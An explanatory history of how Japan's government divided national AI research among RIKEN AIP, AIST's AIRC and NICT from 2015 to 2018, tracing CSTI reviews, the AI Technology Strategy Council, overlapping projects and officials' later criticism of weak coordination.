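# RIKEN AIP, AIST and NICT: how Japan divided national AI research among three centers

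## Three ministries, three centers and the council set over them, 2015–2016

The Japanese government runs artificial intelligence research at three national centers, each in a different public institute and answerable to a different ministry. In April 2016 it set up the AI Technology Strategy Council (the Council) to steer all three. The Council took shape during a dispute over whether two of the centers should share a site and work as one.

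The newest center belongs to RIKEN, a large institute for basic science under the Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT). RIKEN set up its Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (RIKEN AIP) on 14 April 2016. Masashi Sugiyama of the University of Tokyo formally took office as its first director on 1 July. He specializes in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs work out their rules from data.

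The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) already had a center. Its National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) had opened the Artificial Intelligence Research Center (AIRC) in 2015, with Jun'ichi Tsujii as director. Companies soon began meeting there to compare their uses of data and AI, according to the Artificial Intelligence Technology Consortium's *Fiscal 2016 Business Plan* (2016).

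The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) relied on older laboratories at its National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT). MIC (2016) listed two, CiNet and the Universal Communication Research Institute (UCRI). CiNet opened in Osaka in 2013 and applies brain science to communications technology. UCRI opened in Kyoto Prefecture in 2000 and works on speech translation and on extracting answers from internet text. CiNet's director, Toshio Yanagida, represented NICT when the heads of the three centers met.

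Each ministry made its own budget request and distributed the money by its own route. METI, for instance, funded its main AI and robotics programme through the funding agency NEDO, which contracted the work out to companies and universities. *AI, Big Data and IoT Research and the Realization of Society 5.0* (Anzai, 2016), a lecture by the Council's chair, set out the main programmes for fiscal 2016 (April 2016 to March 2017).

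| Ministry | Institute | Center and director | Opened | Main AI programme, fiscal 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEXT | RIKEN | RIKEN AIP, Masashi Sugiyama | April 2016 | AIP Project, 5.45 billion yen |
| METI | AIST | AIRC, Jun'ichi Tsujii | 2015 | Next-generation AI and robot technologies, 3.06 billion yen |
| MIC | NICT | CiNet, Toshio Yanagida; UCRI | 2013; 2000 | Global Communication Plan, 1.26 billion yen |

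The ministries' programmes, including one smaller METI item, came to about 10 billion yen. Anzai compared this with the 5.59 trillion yen that six large American companies were spending on research and development. The comparison is uneven because the American figure covers all their research, not just AI. Still, it explains why Japanese officials worried so much about paying for the same work twice.

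### CSTI's objections to the first plan

The dispute began with a routine evaluation by the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), the Cabinet Office body that sets science policy. CSTI evaluates in advance any new research programme likely to cost the state about 30 billion yen or more. MEXT's AIP Project, which was to pay for the new RIKEN center and a linked set of research grants, was well above that threshold, because MEXT planned to run it for ten years and wanted 10 billion yen for the first year alone. A review panel led by Toshiaki Shirai of the instrument maker Yokogawa Electric met twice in the autumn of 2015, with members from universities, NTT, Fujitsu and the newspaper Nikkei.

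CSTI (2015) published its verdict on 18 December. It accepted the case for public money because Japan was strong in components but weak in designing whole systems, it was short of trained people, and other governments were already acting. But CSTI found the plan inadequate in many respects. MEXT had promised an "integrated platform" for AI, big data, connected devices and cyber security without making clear what the platform was or what integrating the four would achieve. The center also had no director. CSTI wanted targets for three, five and ten years ahead, and a choice of fields in which to concentrate money. It also wanted companies involved in the research from the start, since it doubted that MEXT's proposed links with industry would have much effect.

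CSTI's remarks on coordination went furthest. MEXT had offered joint symposia, a common web portal and a joint committee of the three ministries. It had also outlined a division of work in which MEXT would build a platform for scientific research, METI a center to carry basic research into use, and MIC an integrated platform for communications technology. CSTI welcomed the common purpose but also wanted a leader over the three ministries' work, and it wanted RIKEN's planned center and AIRC brought together in one place so that they could be operated as a single unit. MEXT was to work out both without waiting for a director.

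Both demands were less definite than they sound. In its summary, CSTI described a leader who would oversee the three ministries' efforts, but in the detailed findings the same leader would "oversee and advise", which could be a much weaker job. CSTI did not propose abolishing either center or moving one to another ministry, and its proposal did not include NICT's laboratories.

CSTI sent its findings to the education minister and asked for changes to the AIP Project's plan and budget. The review allowed CSTI to recommend a common site, but gave it no authority over METI, which oversaw AIRC. CSTI would, however, evaluate the project again before major spending began. MEXT received a little over half of the 10 billion yen it had requested.

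### The Council and its powers

CSTI's standing evaluation committee, the body above Shirai's panel, opened the second review on 5 April 2016. Its members asked what the prospects were for integrating the two centers, and whether they could assume that MEXT was still pursuing integration. The committee's list of points on the project, *AIP* (2016), includes these questions and a complaint that the three ministries were busy with structures and management when they should have been discussing Japan's strategy for AI research.

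A week later, on 12 April, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe told a meeting of government and business leaders that Japan would draw up research goals and an industrial roadmap for AI within the fiscal year. He said he would create a council to do this, free of "vertical divisions", the usual Japanese phrase for ministries working in isolation from one another. The Council first met on 18 April. MEXT then presented it to the reviewers as the answer to their demand for a leader.

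MEXT's *Outline of Work on Coordination among the Three Ministries* lists the council's members. Yuichiro Anzai, an AI researcher who headed the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, was the chair. Kazuo Kyuma, a full-time member of CSTI, was the adviser, and he also chaired the CSTI committee that was reviewing the AIP Project. The nine ordinary members were the heads of five state agencies (RIKEN, AIST, NICT and the funding agencies JST and NEDO), the presidents of the universities of Tokyo and Osaka, and two representatives of the business federation Keidanren. Bureau chiefs from the three ministries attended, and the ministries jointly supplied the secretariat.

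Two bodies worked under the council. The directors of the three centers met in the research coordination council to agree on topics for joint research. The industry coordination council, under the two Keidanren members, handled the roadmap, training, access to data and support for start-ups.

So five of the nine ordinary members ran agencies that the Council was supposed to coordinate, and its staff came from the ministries whose divisions it was supposed to overcome. This had an advantage, because people who have agreed to a plan are more likely to carry it out, and an outside chief with no agency heads on the Council might have achieved nothing. But Anzai had no staff of his own to tell him that two ministries were funding the same thing.

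The Council had some influence on what the ministries asked for in their budgets. MIC's *Progress of the AI Technology Strategy Council*, a report by the Council's secretariat, set out research priorities for the fiscal 2017 requests: research on urgent social problems, the basic technologies that would serve it, and contributions to cross-ministry programmes. These priorities seem broad enough to cover almost any AI project. The ministries still made separate requests. According to Anzai, MEXT requested 9.6 billion yen for the AIP Project, METI 3.96 billion for its AI and robotics programme, and MIC 1.2 billion for a new communications platform.

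When the ministries and Anzai described the Council in 2016, they did not mention a power to approve, cut or move money. The Cabinet Office's *On the AI Technology Strategy Council* (2017) described it as the command post that bound the five agencies together, and did not mention budgets either. The Cabinet Office put AI spending across all ministries at 48.7 billion yen for fiscal 2016, but this total was incomplete because it left out items within the institutes' general grants, where the office could not separate the AI share.

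Real control over money lay with the ministries and RIKEN AIP's director, not the Council. The ministries decided what to request. Officials explained in CSTI's *AIP Project Review Panel, Second Meeting* (2016) that RIKEN AIP's funds arrived as a state subsidy, which the director, Sugiyama, could divide among teams and topics. He also set the research plan and signed agreements with other institutes. CSTI had pressed for a strong director, but Sugiyama's powers strengthened RIKEN AIP as a separate center, which CSTI had wanted to run jointly with AIRC.

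### Linked laboratories in place of a common site

When the review panel met again on 27 May, MEXT replied to the question about integration without saying yes or no. It said RIKEN would find new premises wherever was most convenient for researchers from Japan and abroad, and expected to take bids in early June. The research coordination council would consider the convenience of all three institutes and aim to concentrate functions "at management level". RIKEN and AIST would also seek closer ties, possibly including linked laboratories and offices.

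An annex listed measures the ministries were considering. Scientists and research managers could hold joint appointments at two institutions, and each institute could open a laboratory or office at the others' main sites. The ministries were also considering joint meetings to present results and a common laboratory in Silicon Valley.

These offers differed considerably in how much they could have reduced overlap. A scientist with posts at both RIKEN and AIST can carry ideas between them and may notice that two teams are working on the same problem, but has no authority to stop either. A linked laboratory does the same for a whole group. Common management would have come nearest to what CSTI had in mind, because one person could have weighed a RIKEN project against an AIST one, but it was also the vaguest offer. MEXT did not say which functions the centers would give up, who would take them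 over or when, and it gave no reason for keeping the two centers apart.

Sugiyama told the reviewers that he was working out with his fellow directors, Tsujii and Yanagida, which research to do together and which to do separately (CSTI, *AIP Project Review Panel, First Meeting*, 2016). In June, MEXT was still planning to open RIKEN's own premises in the autumn.

By September CSTI was again asking for a common location, now for the sites of all three ministries, to encourage exchange among researchers. In December 2015 it had wanted a common location so that RIKEN's center and AIRC could be operated as a single unit. That earlier demand now appeared only in an appendix reprinting the earlier findings. In his lecture of 4 October, Anzai still showed three centers under three ministries. He spoke of joint teams on several topics but reported no common site, linked laboratory or manager with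 authority over two centers. As far as the 2016 record shows, the substitutes for integration remained proposals.

### Who would find the duplicates

Before the panel met on 21 June, the reviewers asked the ministries in writing what roles and powers the Council and the research coordination council had. They also asked who would identify duplicated or missing research topics, who would arrange the three ministries' work for the best overall result, and who would take responsibility for the strategy.

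MEXT answered that the prime minister had ordered the Council created as the command post for AI, that the center directors would report to it, and that it would instruct them as needed. It said the Council and its two subordinate bodies would discuss joint topics thoroughly and reach the best overall result "under the chair's leadership."

This deals with one of the reviewers' questions by naming the chair as the person who would pursue the common interest. It does not name anyone to look for duplicate projects, unless the three directors were to do it, and each of them had an obvious reason not to list his own. The question about responsibility went unanswered. As chair, Anzai could persuade, and he had the prime minister's instruction behind him, but nothing in the Council's published design would have let him choose between MEXT and METI if both had insisted on keeping a project.

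That same afternoon, MEXT described its planned platform to the review panel as a common base for research, trials and practical use in many fields. A METI official attending as an observer then said that his ministry had been developing a software platform for industry since the previous year, and that he would like RIKEN AIP to aim for one that served scientists. His suggestion would separate two platforms with overlapping purposes, and he added that the Council would settle the details. The exchange suggests that ministries can catch such overlaps by talking to each other, but METI was there only because CSTI's committee had asked in April to hear from the other ministries.

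The ministries had a fair excuse, because the Council was two months old. At its first meeting, members had at least warned against the old competition for budgets and researchers. Anzai later listed avoiding duplication among the Council's aims.

The evaluation committee discussed the draft of the second review on 27 July. According to CSTI's *Minutes of the 117th Meeting of the Evaluation Committee* (2016), a member named Ueno, from the consultancy Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting, objected to the draft's request that the ministries "share" their vision, research goals and roadmap. She feared that each ministry would bring its own plan and they would simply agree not to interfere with one another. She wanted them to settle on one national strategy before dividing the work. Enomoto, an official from MEXT, assured her that the three ministries were writing a joint strategy and hoped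 to have a draft by August or September. He also said that their talks had started from what each center was already doing, an approach rather close to the one Ueno had warned against.

Another member, Kitamura of Kyoto University, complained that the project seemed to promise everything, and asked for a map linking specific lines of basic research to specific social problems. Such detail also matters for avoiding duplication, because nobody can tell whether two centers overlap until both have said fairly precisely what they will do. Sugiyama promised the map and replied that his center would focus on basic technology and develop it to the point where others could apply it.

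In its second evaluation, issued on 15 September, CSTI (2016) credited MEXT with real progress. RIKEN AIP had a director and a support staff, the platform was now defined as a set of databases and software tools, and the center had picked targets such as support for difficult surgery and the inspection of aging infrastructure. The overall research strategy and effective coordination among the ministries were still missing. Ueno's objection had influenced CSTI, which now told the ministries to "unify" their vision, goals and roadmap, and to seek the best result for the country rather than for each ministry.

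CSTI then made recommendations about the Council, which Shirai had called perhaps a little unusual because the Council lay outside the formal scope of the review. CSTI found that the Council's roles and powers were not sufficiently defined, which amounts to rejecting the answer MEXT had given in June. It suggested that the Council draw up the national strategy, check each center's progress regularly and revise the strategy as conditions changed, while the directors decided on research within their own centers. The Council could then have discovered overlaps, but it could not have ended one against a ministry's wishes, because CSTI did not propose giving it control over budgets either.

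At the CSTI meeting that approved the evaluation, Prime Minister Abe said that public and private money for AI was limited. He asked RIKEN, as the institute mainly for basic research, and AIST, as the one mainly for practical use, to clarify their division of roles under the Council. He did not mention a common site. Nine months earlier, CSTI had asked for the two centers to operate as one. The task of defining their separate roles passed to the national strategy of March 2017.

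## Who was to do what: the 2017 strategy and the overlaps it left

In the spring of 2016, almost a year before the national strategy, MEXT's outline for the CSTI reviewers gave a rough division of work, listing examples of the research each ministry was concentrating on. The directors of the three centers were supposed to use this list to prepare research plans and a draft division of roles by June. The Council published its own division on 31 March 2017, in the *AI Technology Strategy* (2017).

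| Center and ministry | The ministry's priorities, spring 2016 | The center's main work, March 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| RIKEN AIP (MEXT) | Basic research, early-stage technologies, large computers, training | Basic research, such as new algorithms that learn accurately from little data |
| AIRC (METI) | Applied research, evaluation methods, standards, large goal-directed research | Applying such results in industry, for example to the movements of robots |
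| NICT (MIC) | Brain research, speech recognition and translation, analysis of social knowledge, networks | Language processing, speech translation, brain research |

The Council set out the 2017 division in a single note beneath the centers' names. It described what each center was mainly doing and did not tell any of them to stop anything. It also left out several jobs that the ministries had claimed in 2016, and some of these moved to other bodies. MEXT had claimed the large computers, but for shared computing the Council chose a machine that AIST was going to build under METI. Training went to several bodies, including JST under MEXT and NEDO under METI. Seven weeks after the strategy came out, Anzai still showed a shortened version of the 2016 list in a lecture.

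Sugiyama (2017) gave his own account that August in *The Challenge of RIKEN's Center for Advanced Intelligence Project*, an editorial in a computing society's magazine. He wrote that AIRC leaned toward industry and NICT toward language and the brain, so he had based his center on mathematical research to complement them. If so, the division arose partly because he fitted the newest center's work around that of the two older ones, which kept their existing work.

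### Divided by stage and by subject

The Council separated RIKEN AIP from AIRC by stage of research, with RIKEN finding new methods and AIST putting them to use. It separated NICT from both by subject. In a November 2017 presentation, MIC described NICT's work on language and the brain as running continuously from basic to applied research.

In April 2016, CSTI's evaluation committee had asked the ministries to divide roles and topics by field and by time horizon. The Council partly divided the work by field when it named the institutes responsible for each joint theme. Its roadmap had three phases. Until about 2020, each industry would use AI on its own data. From then until 2025 or 2030, AI and data would spread across industries, and after that the industries would merge into one connected system. The Council asked the three centers to take on difficult topics from the two later phases,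 but it did not say which center should work on which phase.

A division by stage works only if the two institutes agree where basic research ends, and AIRC did a good deal of basic research itself. Two days before the strategy appeared, Tsujii presented AIRC's main NEDO project (2015 to 2019), whose first heading was large-scale, goal-oriented basic research. AIST's evaluation report (2017) for the department that includes AIRC described work on each of its main topics at every stage, from basic research to joint development with companies.

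AIRC had a reason to do basic research alongside applied work. In AIST's brochure *Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, the mathematician Kenji Nagata said he had joined because he wanted to work where people put technology to use. He studied Bayesian inference, a way of revising probabilities as evidence comes in, and was using machine learning to predict the reactions of new catalysts with chemists elsewhere in AIST. Had METI enforced the division strictly, Nagata would have had to move to RIKEN, away from the chemists. RIKEN AIP, meanwhile, extended into applied work. Sugiyama divided it into three groups, for general-purpose methods, technology aimed at particular goals, and AI in society.

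Dividing the work by subject caused a different problem, because research on language and the brain is also useful in other fields. NICT ran WISDOM X, a system that answers questions using more than four billion web pages. AIRC researchers were building programs to answer complex questions from databases and to check whether one statement follows from another. AIST's department also planned AI based on models of the brain, although brain research was NICT's subject.

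The clearest overlap was in learning from small amounts of data, the task that the Council had given RIKEN AIP. Most machine-learning programs need many examples, which are hard to collect for rare diseases or unusual factory faults, so a method that needs few would be useful in almost every field. In January 2017 MIC announced that it would use findings from brain science to develop such a method, starting in fiscal 2017. AIRC already had an object-recognition program that, according to the brochure, reached 92 percent accuracy with 20 or fewer images, while a conventional method needed 80 images to reach 90 percent.

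So all three ministries were paying for research on learning from little data. This was not necessarily wasteful, because a mathematician, a brain scientist and a robotics engineer will approach the problem differently, and it is reasonable to fund several approaches when nobody knows which will work. But on paper the Council had given the problem to one center. It had not chosen to run three attempts, and the other two ministries carried on with their own plans.

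### Three joint themes

The Council used three criteria to choose topics for joint work. A topic should need continuous effort from basic research to practical use, promise too little short-term profit for companies to develop it alone, or belong to an area where competitors gain by cooperating, such as international standards. All three are good reasons for state funding, but only the first is also a reason for two centers to work together, and none helps to decide which center should do which part.

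The Council assigned the themes as follows:

- **Productivity** went to RIKEN and AIST. They would develop factories able to make many kinds of goods in small quantities, as customers ask for them.
- **Health** went to all three institutes. They would develop systems to detect diseases early, including dementia, and to help choose treatments.
- **Mobility** went to NICT and AIST. They would add meaning to map data and make travel more useful with communication technology, alongside the automated driving project in SIP, a Cabinet Office research programme that cuts across ministries.

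The strategy's second annex breaks these themes into projects that do not quite match the assignments. Under productivity, the Council also listed a multilingual speech translation system, which looks like NICT's work, although the main text assigns productivity to RIKEN and AIST alone. The annex also has a theme on natural disasters, with damage estimates from satellite images and a system to sort reports from people on the ground. The Council presented all of this as a sketch and left the topics and data open to revision.

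### Medical images in the health theme

Health is the best example of how the division worked, because all three institutes took part and the annex lists three groups of health projects. One group, plainly NICT's, covers a search for signs of disease in scans of brain activity, a database of brain information, and neurofeedback, in which patients watch their own brain activity and learn to change it.

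A group that is probably AIST's begins with software to support diagnosis from still images, such as pictures of cells, and from ultrasound and endoscope video. It then covers treatment choices based on patient records, support for care services, and robots that take over the skills of experienced drug researchers. This closely matches the brochure. AIRC was writing software to mark suspected tumors in breast ultrasound and tissue samples, and combining AI with robot experiments to find drugs.

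That leaves one group of projects for RIKEN. These would analyze MRI scans and blood images, predict whether a cancer drug will work, estimate disease risk from large population studies, support mental function through guided conversation, and assess whether transplanted cells might form tumors.

Medical image analysis therefore appears twice, apparently once for AIST and once for RIKEN. The two entries mostly complement each other in the images they cover. MRI scans and ultrasound video come from different machines and look quite different, so a program trained on one cannot simply be applied to the other. The entries overlap most in microscopy, since an image of blood is usually an image of cells.

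The entries come much closer to duplication in their methods. Both teams would need hospitals to supply images, doctors to mark what is abnormal, and programs that learn from the limited number of images doctors have time to mark. One team could have built many of these programs for both institutes. The annex does not show whether the teams planned to do this, because the Council did not specify the hospitals, the accuracy it expected or, in most cases, the diseases.

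The two entries also depart from the division by stage, since both institutes were to build diagnostic tools, each for its own types of image. Under that division, RIKEN would have worked out how to learn from a few marked images, and AIST would have applied the method to MRI, ultrasound and everything else. Having both build tools has some merit, because people who develop new methods find the faults sooner when they try them on real scans. But it divided the work by application, which the Council had not mentioned when it described the centers' roles.

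The projects were to come together in a trial of a combined medical support system, with partners from industry and universities. The Council put off deciding who would make sure that the parts fitted together. A note in the annex leaves the choice of a leader for each project to later discussion.

### Sharing data and computers

The Council proposed moving researchers between centers because it expected copyright law to prevent the centers from sharing collections of web pages directly. A center without the data would second people to the center that held it, or arrange joint posts there, so that they could work on the data on site. The Council called this "virtual" data sharing. NICT, which had four billion pages, would have been an obvious host.

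This could work, but only on a small scale, because every project needs a researcher who is willing to move and two employers who agree to the terms. Access presumably ends with the posting. Elsewhere in the strategy, the Council observed that a model trained on data can be worth more than the data, and it wanted a system for circulating such models. But it did not say whether a researcher on secondment could bring one back.

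For computing, the Council proposed shared use of AIST's planned AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI). AIST designed ABCI to perform at least 130 quadrillion operations per second at the reduced precision that suits deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks. Sharing ABCI was perhaps the measure in the strategy most likely to save money, because the centers could avoid buying three large machines and no director would have to give up a research topic.

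### Money and staff

Official figures for the three centers measure different things. RIKEN AIP's cost is the easiest to determine. According to papers published by the Cabinet Office, MEXT kept the center's subsidy separate from RIKEN's general grant so that a poor evaluation could affect its funding. A later review by MEXT's information committee (2023) lists 35.21 for fiscal 2018, which appears to be the center's budget in hundreds of millions of yen, or about 3.5 billion yen. This figure is not comparable with the AIP Project's budget for fiscal 2016, which also covered JST's grants.

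AIST reported funding for the whole department that contained AIRC and five other research units. In fiscal 2016 the department had 6.97 billion yen, of which 3.77 billion came from competitive public funds, 2.15 billion from AIST's state grant and 1.05 billion from companies.

NICT's AI budget is even harder to find. For fiscal 2018, MIC included the research in a request of 32.8 billion yen for NICT's operating grant, without giving a separate amount. MIC's budget summary for fiscal 2017 lists 600 million yen for a platform to analyze data from connected devices, but this was a ministry programme, not a laboratory's budget. Officials could not have told from these totals whether two centers were paying for the same research.

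The staff numbers are also hard to compare. Nakamura (2017), a commentator on technology policy, wrote that Sugiyama led 30 researchers at RIKEN AIP, mostly in their thirties and forties. The center had begun full operation only that year, after opening an office in Tokyo's Nihonbashi district. Granrath (2018), presenting AIST at a symposium in Düsseldorf, said AIRC had 460 staff. AIRC was certainly larger, but probably not fifteen times larger. AIST's entire department had 296 full-time researchers in fiscal 2016, so the 460 must include many people who were not full-time AIST researchers. The department also reported 32 researchers from companies, 21 invited researchers and 45 student assistants.

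### What had started by February 2018

Anzai and the center directors appeared together at the ministries' first joint symposium on 25 April 2016. A second, planned for that autumn, took place in Osaka on 22 May 2017. MIC's *Holding Second Joint Symposium on Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2017) announced it on the day the strategy came out. Officials later counted the second symposium as publicity for the strategy rather than joint research.

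The Cabinet Office listed the research itself in a follow-up paper for CSTI on 1 February 2018:

| Joint work | Who took part | State in February 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research in machine learning | AIST researchers at RIKEN AIP | Under way |
| AI for cancer research | RIKEN, with a JST project of the National Cancer Center, AIST and others | Under way |
| Work with a private company | RIKEN, AIST and the company | Under way |
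| Machine translation | NICT, on AIST's AI cloud | Under way |
| Care services and the movement of crowds | RIKEN, AIST and others | Under consideration |

The centers did cooperate, sometimes usefully across ministry lines. JST, a MEXT agency, funded cancer research in which METI's AIST took part. AIST researchers had joined RIKEN AIP in basic research, where the division by stage was weakest, and people who work together are likely to notice when they are solving the same problem. NICT used AIST's existing AI cloud, not ABCI, for translation, so it did not need a large computer of its own.

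Officials listed less joint work than the strategy called for. Four of the five items paired RIKEN with AIST. NICT appeared once, as a user of AIST's computers, and no item involved all three centers, even in health. The cancer work fitted the health theme, but officials did not mention the two lines of medical image analysis or the plan to combine them with NICT's brain research. They also did not list a joint project on factories.

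There were also no secondments to share NICT's web data. The AIST researchers had gone to RIKEN for its methods. MIC and NICT had, however, opened a "translation bank" to pool language data. It collected translations from across Japan, and they were asking ministries, research institutes and companies to contribute.

AIST did form close partnerships with companies. Its evaluation report describes joint laboratories with NEC, Sumitomo Electric and Toyota Industries. AIST set up such a laboratory only if the partner agreed to joint research worth at least 100 million yen a year for three years or more. The NEC laboratory, which opened in April 2016, had a named head, three deputies and 21 people in all. The same report has one sentence on AIRC's work with RIKEN AIP and CiNet, stating that it had begun. In the follow-up of February 2018, officials still gave no budget, staff number or project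 leader for any of the centers' joint work.

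## The government's own criticism in 2018

Officials had prepared their list of joint projects for a CSTI meeting on 1 February 2018. Anzai, the three center directors and senior officials from six ministries attended. Several speakers complained that the ministries were still not working together. The complaints were blunter at a Council meeting on 26 June.

The minutes of the two meetings are good evidence of what the people in charge thought, or at least of what they would say in front of one another. They don't establish how much work the centers duplicated, since nobody at either meeting counted overlapping projects, estimated their cost or named a result that Japan had missed because of them. Still, the critics knew the arrangement well because they had helped to run it. Anzai had chaired the Council since 2016, and Kyuma had been its adviser.

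### Unclear roles

Hiroto Izumi, an adviser to the prime minister, opened the February meeting. According to CSTI's minutes, he had just spoken with Anzai, who felt that the ministries were as divided as ever. Anzai and Kyuma had asked him to control the ministries firmly. Izumi, a former official, promised to keep watch over them. He warned that Japan would never catch up with the United States and China if the ministries set up a council and a roadmap for appearances and then did as they liked.

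Anzai's own remarks were milder. He asked the ministries and the centers to communicate and work in the same direction, because creating a council was not progress in itself.

Kyuma, who was chairing, said that each body was still optimizing only its own part and that Japan lacked a plan that was best for the whole country. CSTI had asked the ministries for such a plan in September 2016. Later he asked AIRC and RIKEN AIP to clarify their division of roles, so that together they would cover everything from basic research to near-practical work. MEXT had outlined a division almost two years earlier, and the Council had published its own in 2017. If the Council's adviser still found the roles unclear, they were probably no clearer to a company looking for a research partner.

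Hashimoto, a materials scientist on CSTI, doubted that the ministries shared even a general direction. He understood that Japan meant to combine AI with the physical technologies it was strong in, and he asked Anzai whether the ministries' programmes reflected agreement on this. Kyuma moved on to the next speaker before Anzai could answer.

### What the directors said

None of the directors answered Kyuma's request about roles. Sugiyama and Tsujii had already spoken when he made it, and Yanagida, who spoke next, talked about other things. But the directors' remarks help explain why the roles were hard to separate.

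Sugiyama said that about 100 companies had contacted RIKEN AIP, often wanting a particular job done. The center could not do development work on commission, so he told them to send their own staff, and the center would help those staff develop the technology themselves. It had taken in nearly 100 visiting researchers from more than twenty firms, and he wanted public funding to make it easier for companies to spare people.

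Under the 2017 division, companies with a practical problem would seem to belong at AIRC, but Sugiyama did not mention referring any there. Training may well have served the companies better, since an employee who learns the methods can use them again. It also meant that RIKEN AIP was handling some of the industrial demand the Council had expected AIST to meet.

Kyuma asked Tsujii to talk about how cooperation among ministries, universities and companies could strengthen Japanese AI. Tsujii talked mostly about practical uses instead. He had long argued that AI research needed them, but he now thought the emphasis on them had gone a little too far. A center of AIRC's size could not serve every application. It had to develop core techniques that worked in many fields, then use what it learned in those fields to develop the next ones. He feared that researchers were being drawn into applications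 and bringing too little back to the core research. The neglected problems he listed included how to combine small, scattered data sets and how to handle data whose meaning depends on context.

Kyuma then asked for clearer roles. He presumably meant that RIKEN AIP would handle the core techniques while AIRC worked closer to practical use. That would not have satisfied Tsujii, who wanted to keep both kinds of work together because the applications suggested the next research problems. The two men disagreed about whether AI research should be divided by stage at all, although neither put it that way. A stricter division might have removed some duplication, but it would also have separated the research from the applications that Tsujii wanted to guide it.

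Yanagida wanted a trusted organization to manage shared data. NICT's researchers had to collect their own data on speech and the brain, with companies investing hundreds of millions of yen. No company would share all of this data, he said, but the work also produced a lot of data that the companies did not need for their immediate purposes. The companies liked the idea of pooling this extra data but held back because they had nobody they trusted to manage it. Yanagida suggested placing the people and the system to do this at NICT or CiNet.

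Anzai took this as a suggestion that he wanted all data to be open, which he called a complete misunderstanding. Yanagida said he had never thought so and repeated his request. Kyuma referred the question of which data to open to a CSTI working group. The morning's most concrete proposal for a shared facility therefore ended without a decision.

Izumi closed the meeting by saying that everyone knew what needed doing, but that the hard part was doing it in time. He wanted an action plan with a schedule so that the government could work through the items one by one.

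### A larger Council and a list of measures

The government had already tried one remedy, enlarging the Council from December 2017. It added the Cabinet Office and the ministries of health, agriculture and transport to the three ministries that supplied the Council's secretariat. According to CSTI's list of members, the heads of five more state institutes also joined, for cancer, biomedical research, farming, public works, and shipping, ports and aviation. Ten of the fourteen ordinary members now ran state agencies, up from five of nine in 2016.

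The new ministries had good reason to take part, since they oversaw industries that were supposed to use AI, but they did not make it easier to choose between RIKEN and AIST. Adding the Cabinet Office probably helped more, because it ran none of the three centers and its officials could be frank about the ministries' plans.

One of them, Nitta, presented the draft action plan in June. He told the Council that officials had matched each ministry's measures to the strategy's headings but had not properly checked whether the measures would achieve its goals. The training measures clearly would not, because the existing programmes reached hundreds or thousands of people, while Japan was short of 50,000 advanced IT specialists and 300,000 others. Nitta called the plan a "living document" that the ministries would revise as they went along.

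Ken'ichiro Yamanishi of Mitsubishi Electric, who represented Keidanren, said he could see little unity in the draft, which seemed only to collect what each ministry was doing. He asked the Council and CSTI to act as a real command post and connect the measures. In the minutes CSTI published, Kyuma, by then head of the national farm research institute NARO, complained that the institutes had picked their topics and started work, but there was no mechanism for giving each one a clear role in a topic, or for checking progress and correcting course.

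Kyuma proposed building the work around SIP. According to the Cabinet Office (2018), CSTI chooses each SIP theme, appoints a director and sets the budget, which totalled 28 billion yen across all themes in fiscal 2018. The director chairs a committee of the ministries involved. Under Kyuma's proposal, the ministries' own programmes would cover what SIP could not, and CSTI would manage the whole. This had a clear advantage, because a SIP director starts with a budget and the Council's chair had none. But SIP covers only the themes CSTI selects, so for everything else Kyuma still needed ministries to let CSTI manage programmes they paid for.

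Anzai had recently gained similar but smaller powers as head of the AI and data area of PRISM, another Cabinet Office research programme. His task was to concentrate the government's AI work on the priority fields of the 2017 roadmap. His freedom was limited here too, because PRISM's governing board and the finance authorities had to approve the projects. They had not finished doing so by June, so Nitta left PRISM out of the draft.

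Hiroyuki Yamato, a new member and head of the shipping, ports and aviation institute, said that his institute had too little money and staff to train its own experts. He wanted to start using programs that the three centers had already written within about half a year, and he thought that ordering from abroad might be even faster. It is unclear which center should have helped him, because RIKEN AIP did not do commissioned work and Tsujii thought applications were already taking too much from AI research.

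Hitoshi Nakagama of the National Cancer Center said that separate projects were applying AI to tissue samples and to other medical images. An informed user of such tools, he thought the work was too scattered and wanted a larger platform, with databases designed for a specific purpose. He did not accuse any center of duplication, but his criticism is close to the problem in the 2017 health theme, where medical image analysis appeared twice.

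Anzai lost patience during the discussion. He said that cooperation should already exist and that the Council was repeating the same discussion. But he asked the members to accept the draft for the time being, and nobody objected. At the end he admitted that he was still uneasy about it and said that this was partly his own responsibility.

### The same headings for three ministries

The final version, CSTI's action plan of 17 August 2018, gives most items a goal, a deadline and a responsible ministry, which is an improvement on the 2017 strategy. CSTI described the plan as provisional and promised a full one later. The plan repeats the three centers' joint themes from 2017 and still assigns no project leaders to those themes.

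The plan gives the three centers a leading part in three areas of basic research: AI that learns from limited data, AI that people can trust, and AI that cooperates with people. Under each heading the three ministries have separate entries. These are the main ones:

| Area | MIC | MEXT | METI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from limited data | Methods modeled on the brain, in use by fiscal 2024 | Learning from a few good examples, by 2024 | Adding human knowledge and simulation to handle rare cases, by fiscal 2023 |
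| Trustworthy AI | Using brain science to analyze what happens inside AI programs, by 2025 | A theory of deep learning that makes its decisions understandable, by fiscal 2021 | Explanations that people can follow, by fiscal 2025 |
| Cooperation with people | Measuring how individuals think, feel and decide, by 2025 | Support for group conversations, by fiscal 2025 | Programs that learn skilled workers' know-how through dialogue, by fiscal 2023 |

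The plan now openly lists three attempts at learning from little data, which the 2017 strategy had assigned to RIKEN AIP. The MEXT and METI entries on explaining AI decisions look more alike than these three do, although MEXT's starts from theory and METI's from users' needs.

The plan has no arrangement for comparing the attempts. Each has its own deadline, and no one is responsible for deciding whether METI should use MEXT's theory in its explanations, or which approach to small data deserves more money in 2024. Yamanishi's complaint about the draft also applies to this part of the final plan.

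### The example of AMED

Izumi spoke last at the Council's June meeting, his first. He doubted that the plan would be enough against American and Chinese competition. The draft included a promise to expand effective measures and to merge or abolish weak ones, but he suspected that the secretariat had not thought about how to do this. In the August version, that promise covers the training of IT specialists, but the chapter on research contains no similar promise.

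He then compared the Council with the Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development (AMED), which opened in 2015. The government had created AMED to combine the medical research budgets of several ministries and to manage the research from the laboratory to the clinic. AMED had nine main projects, and its charts showed arrows connecting the ministries, but Izumi said he could not believe that the connections worked. He asked how an ad hoc council could produce cooperation if a single agency had not.

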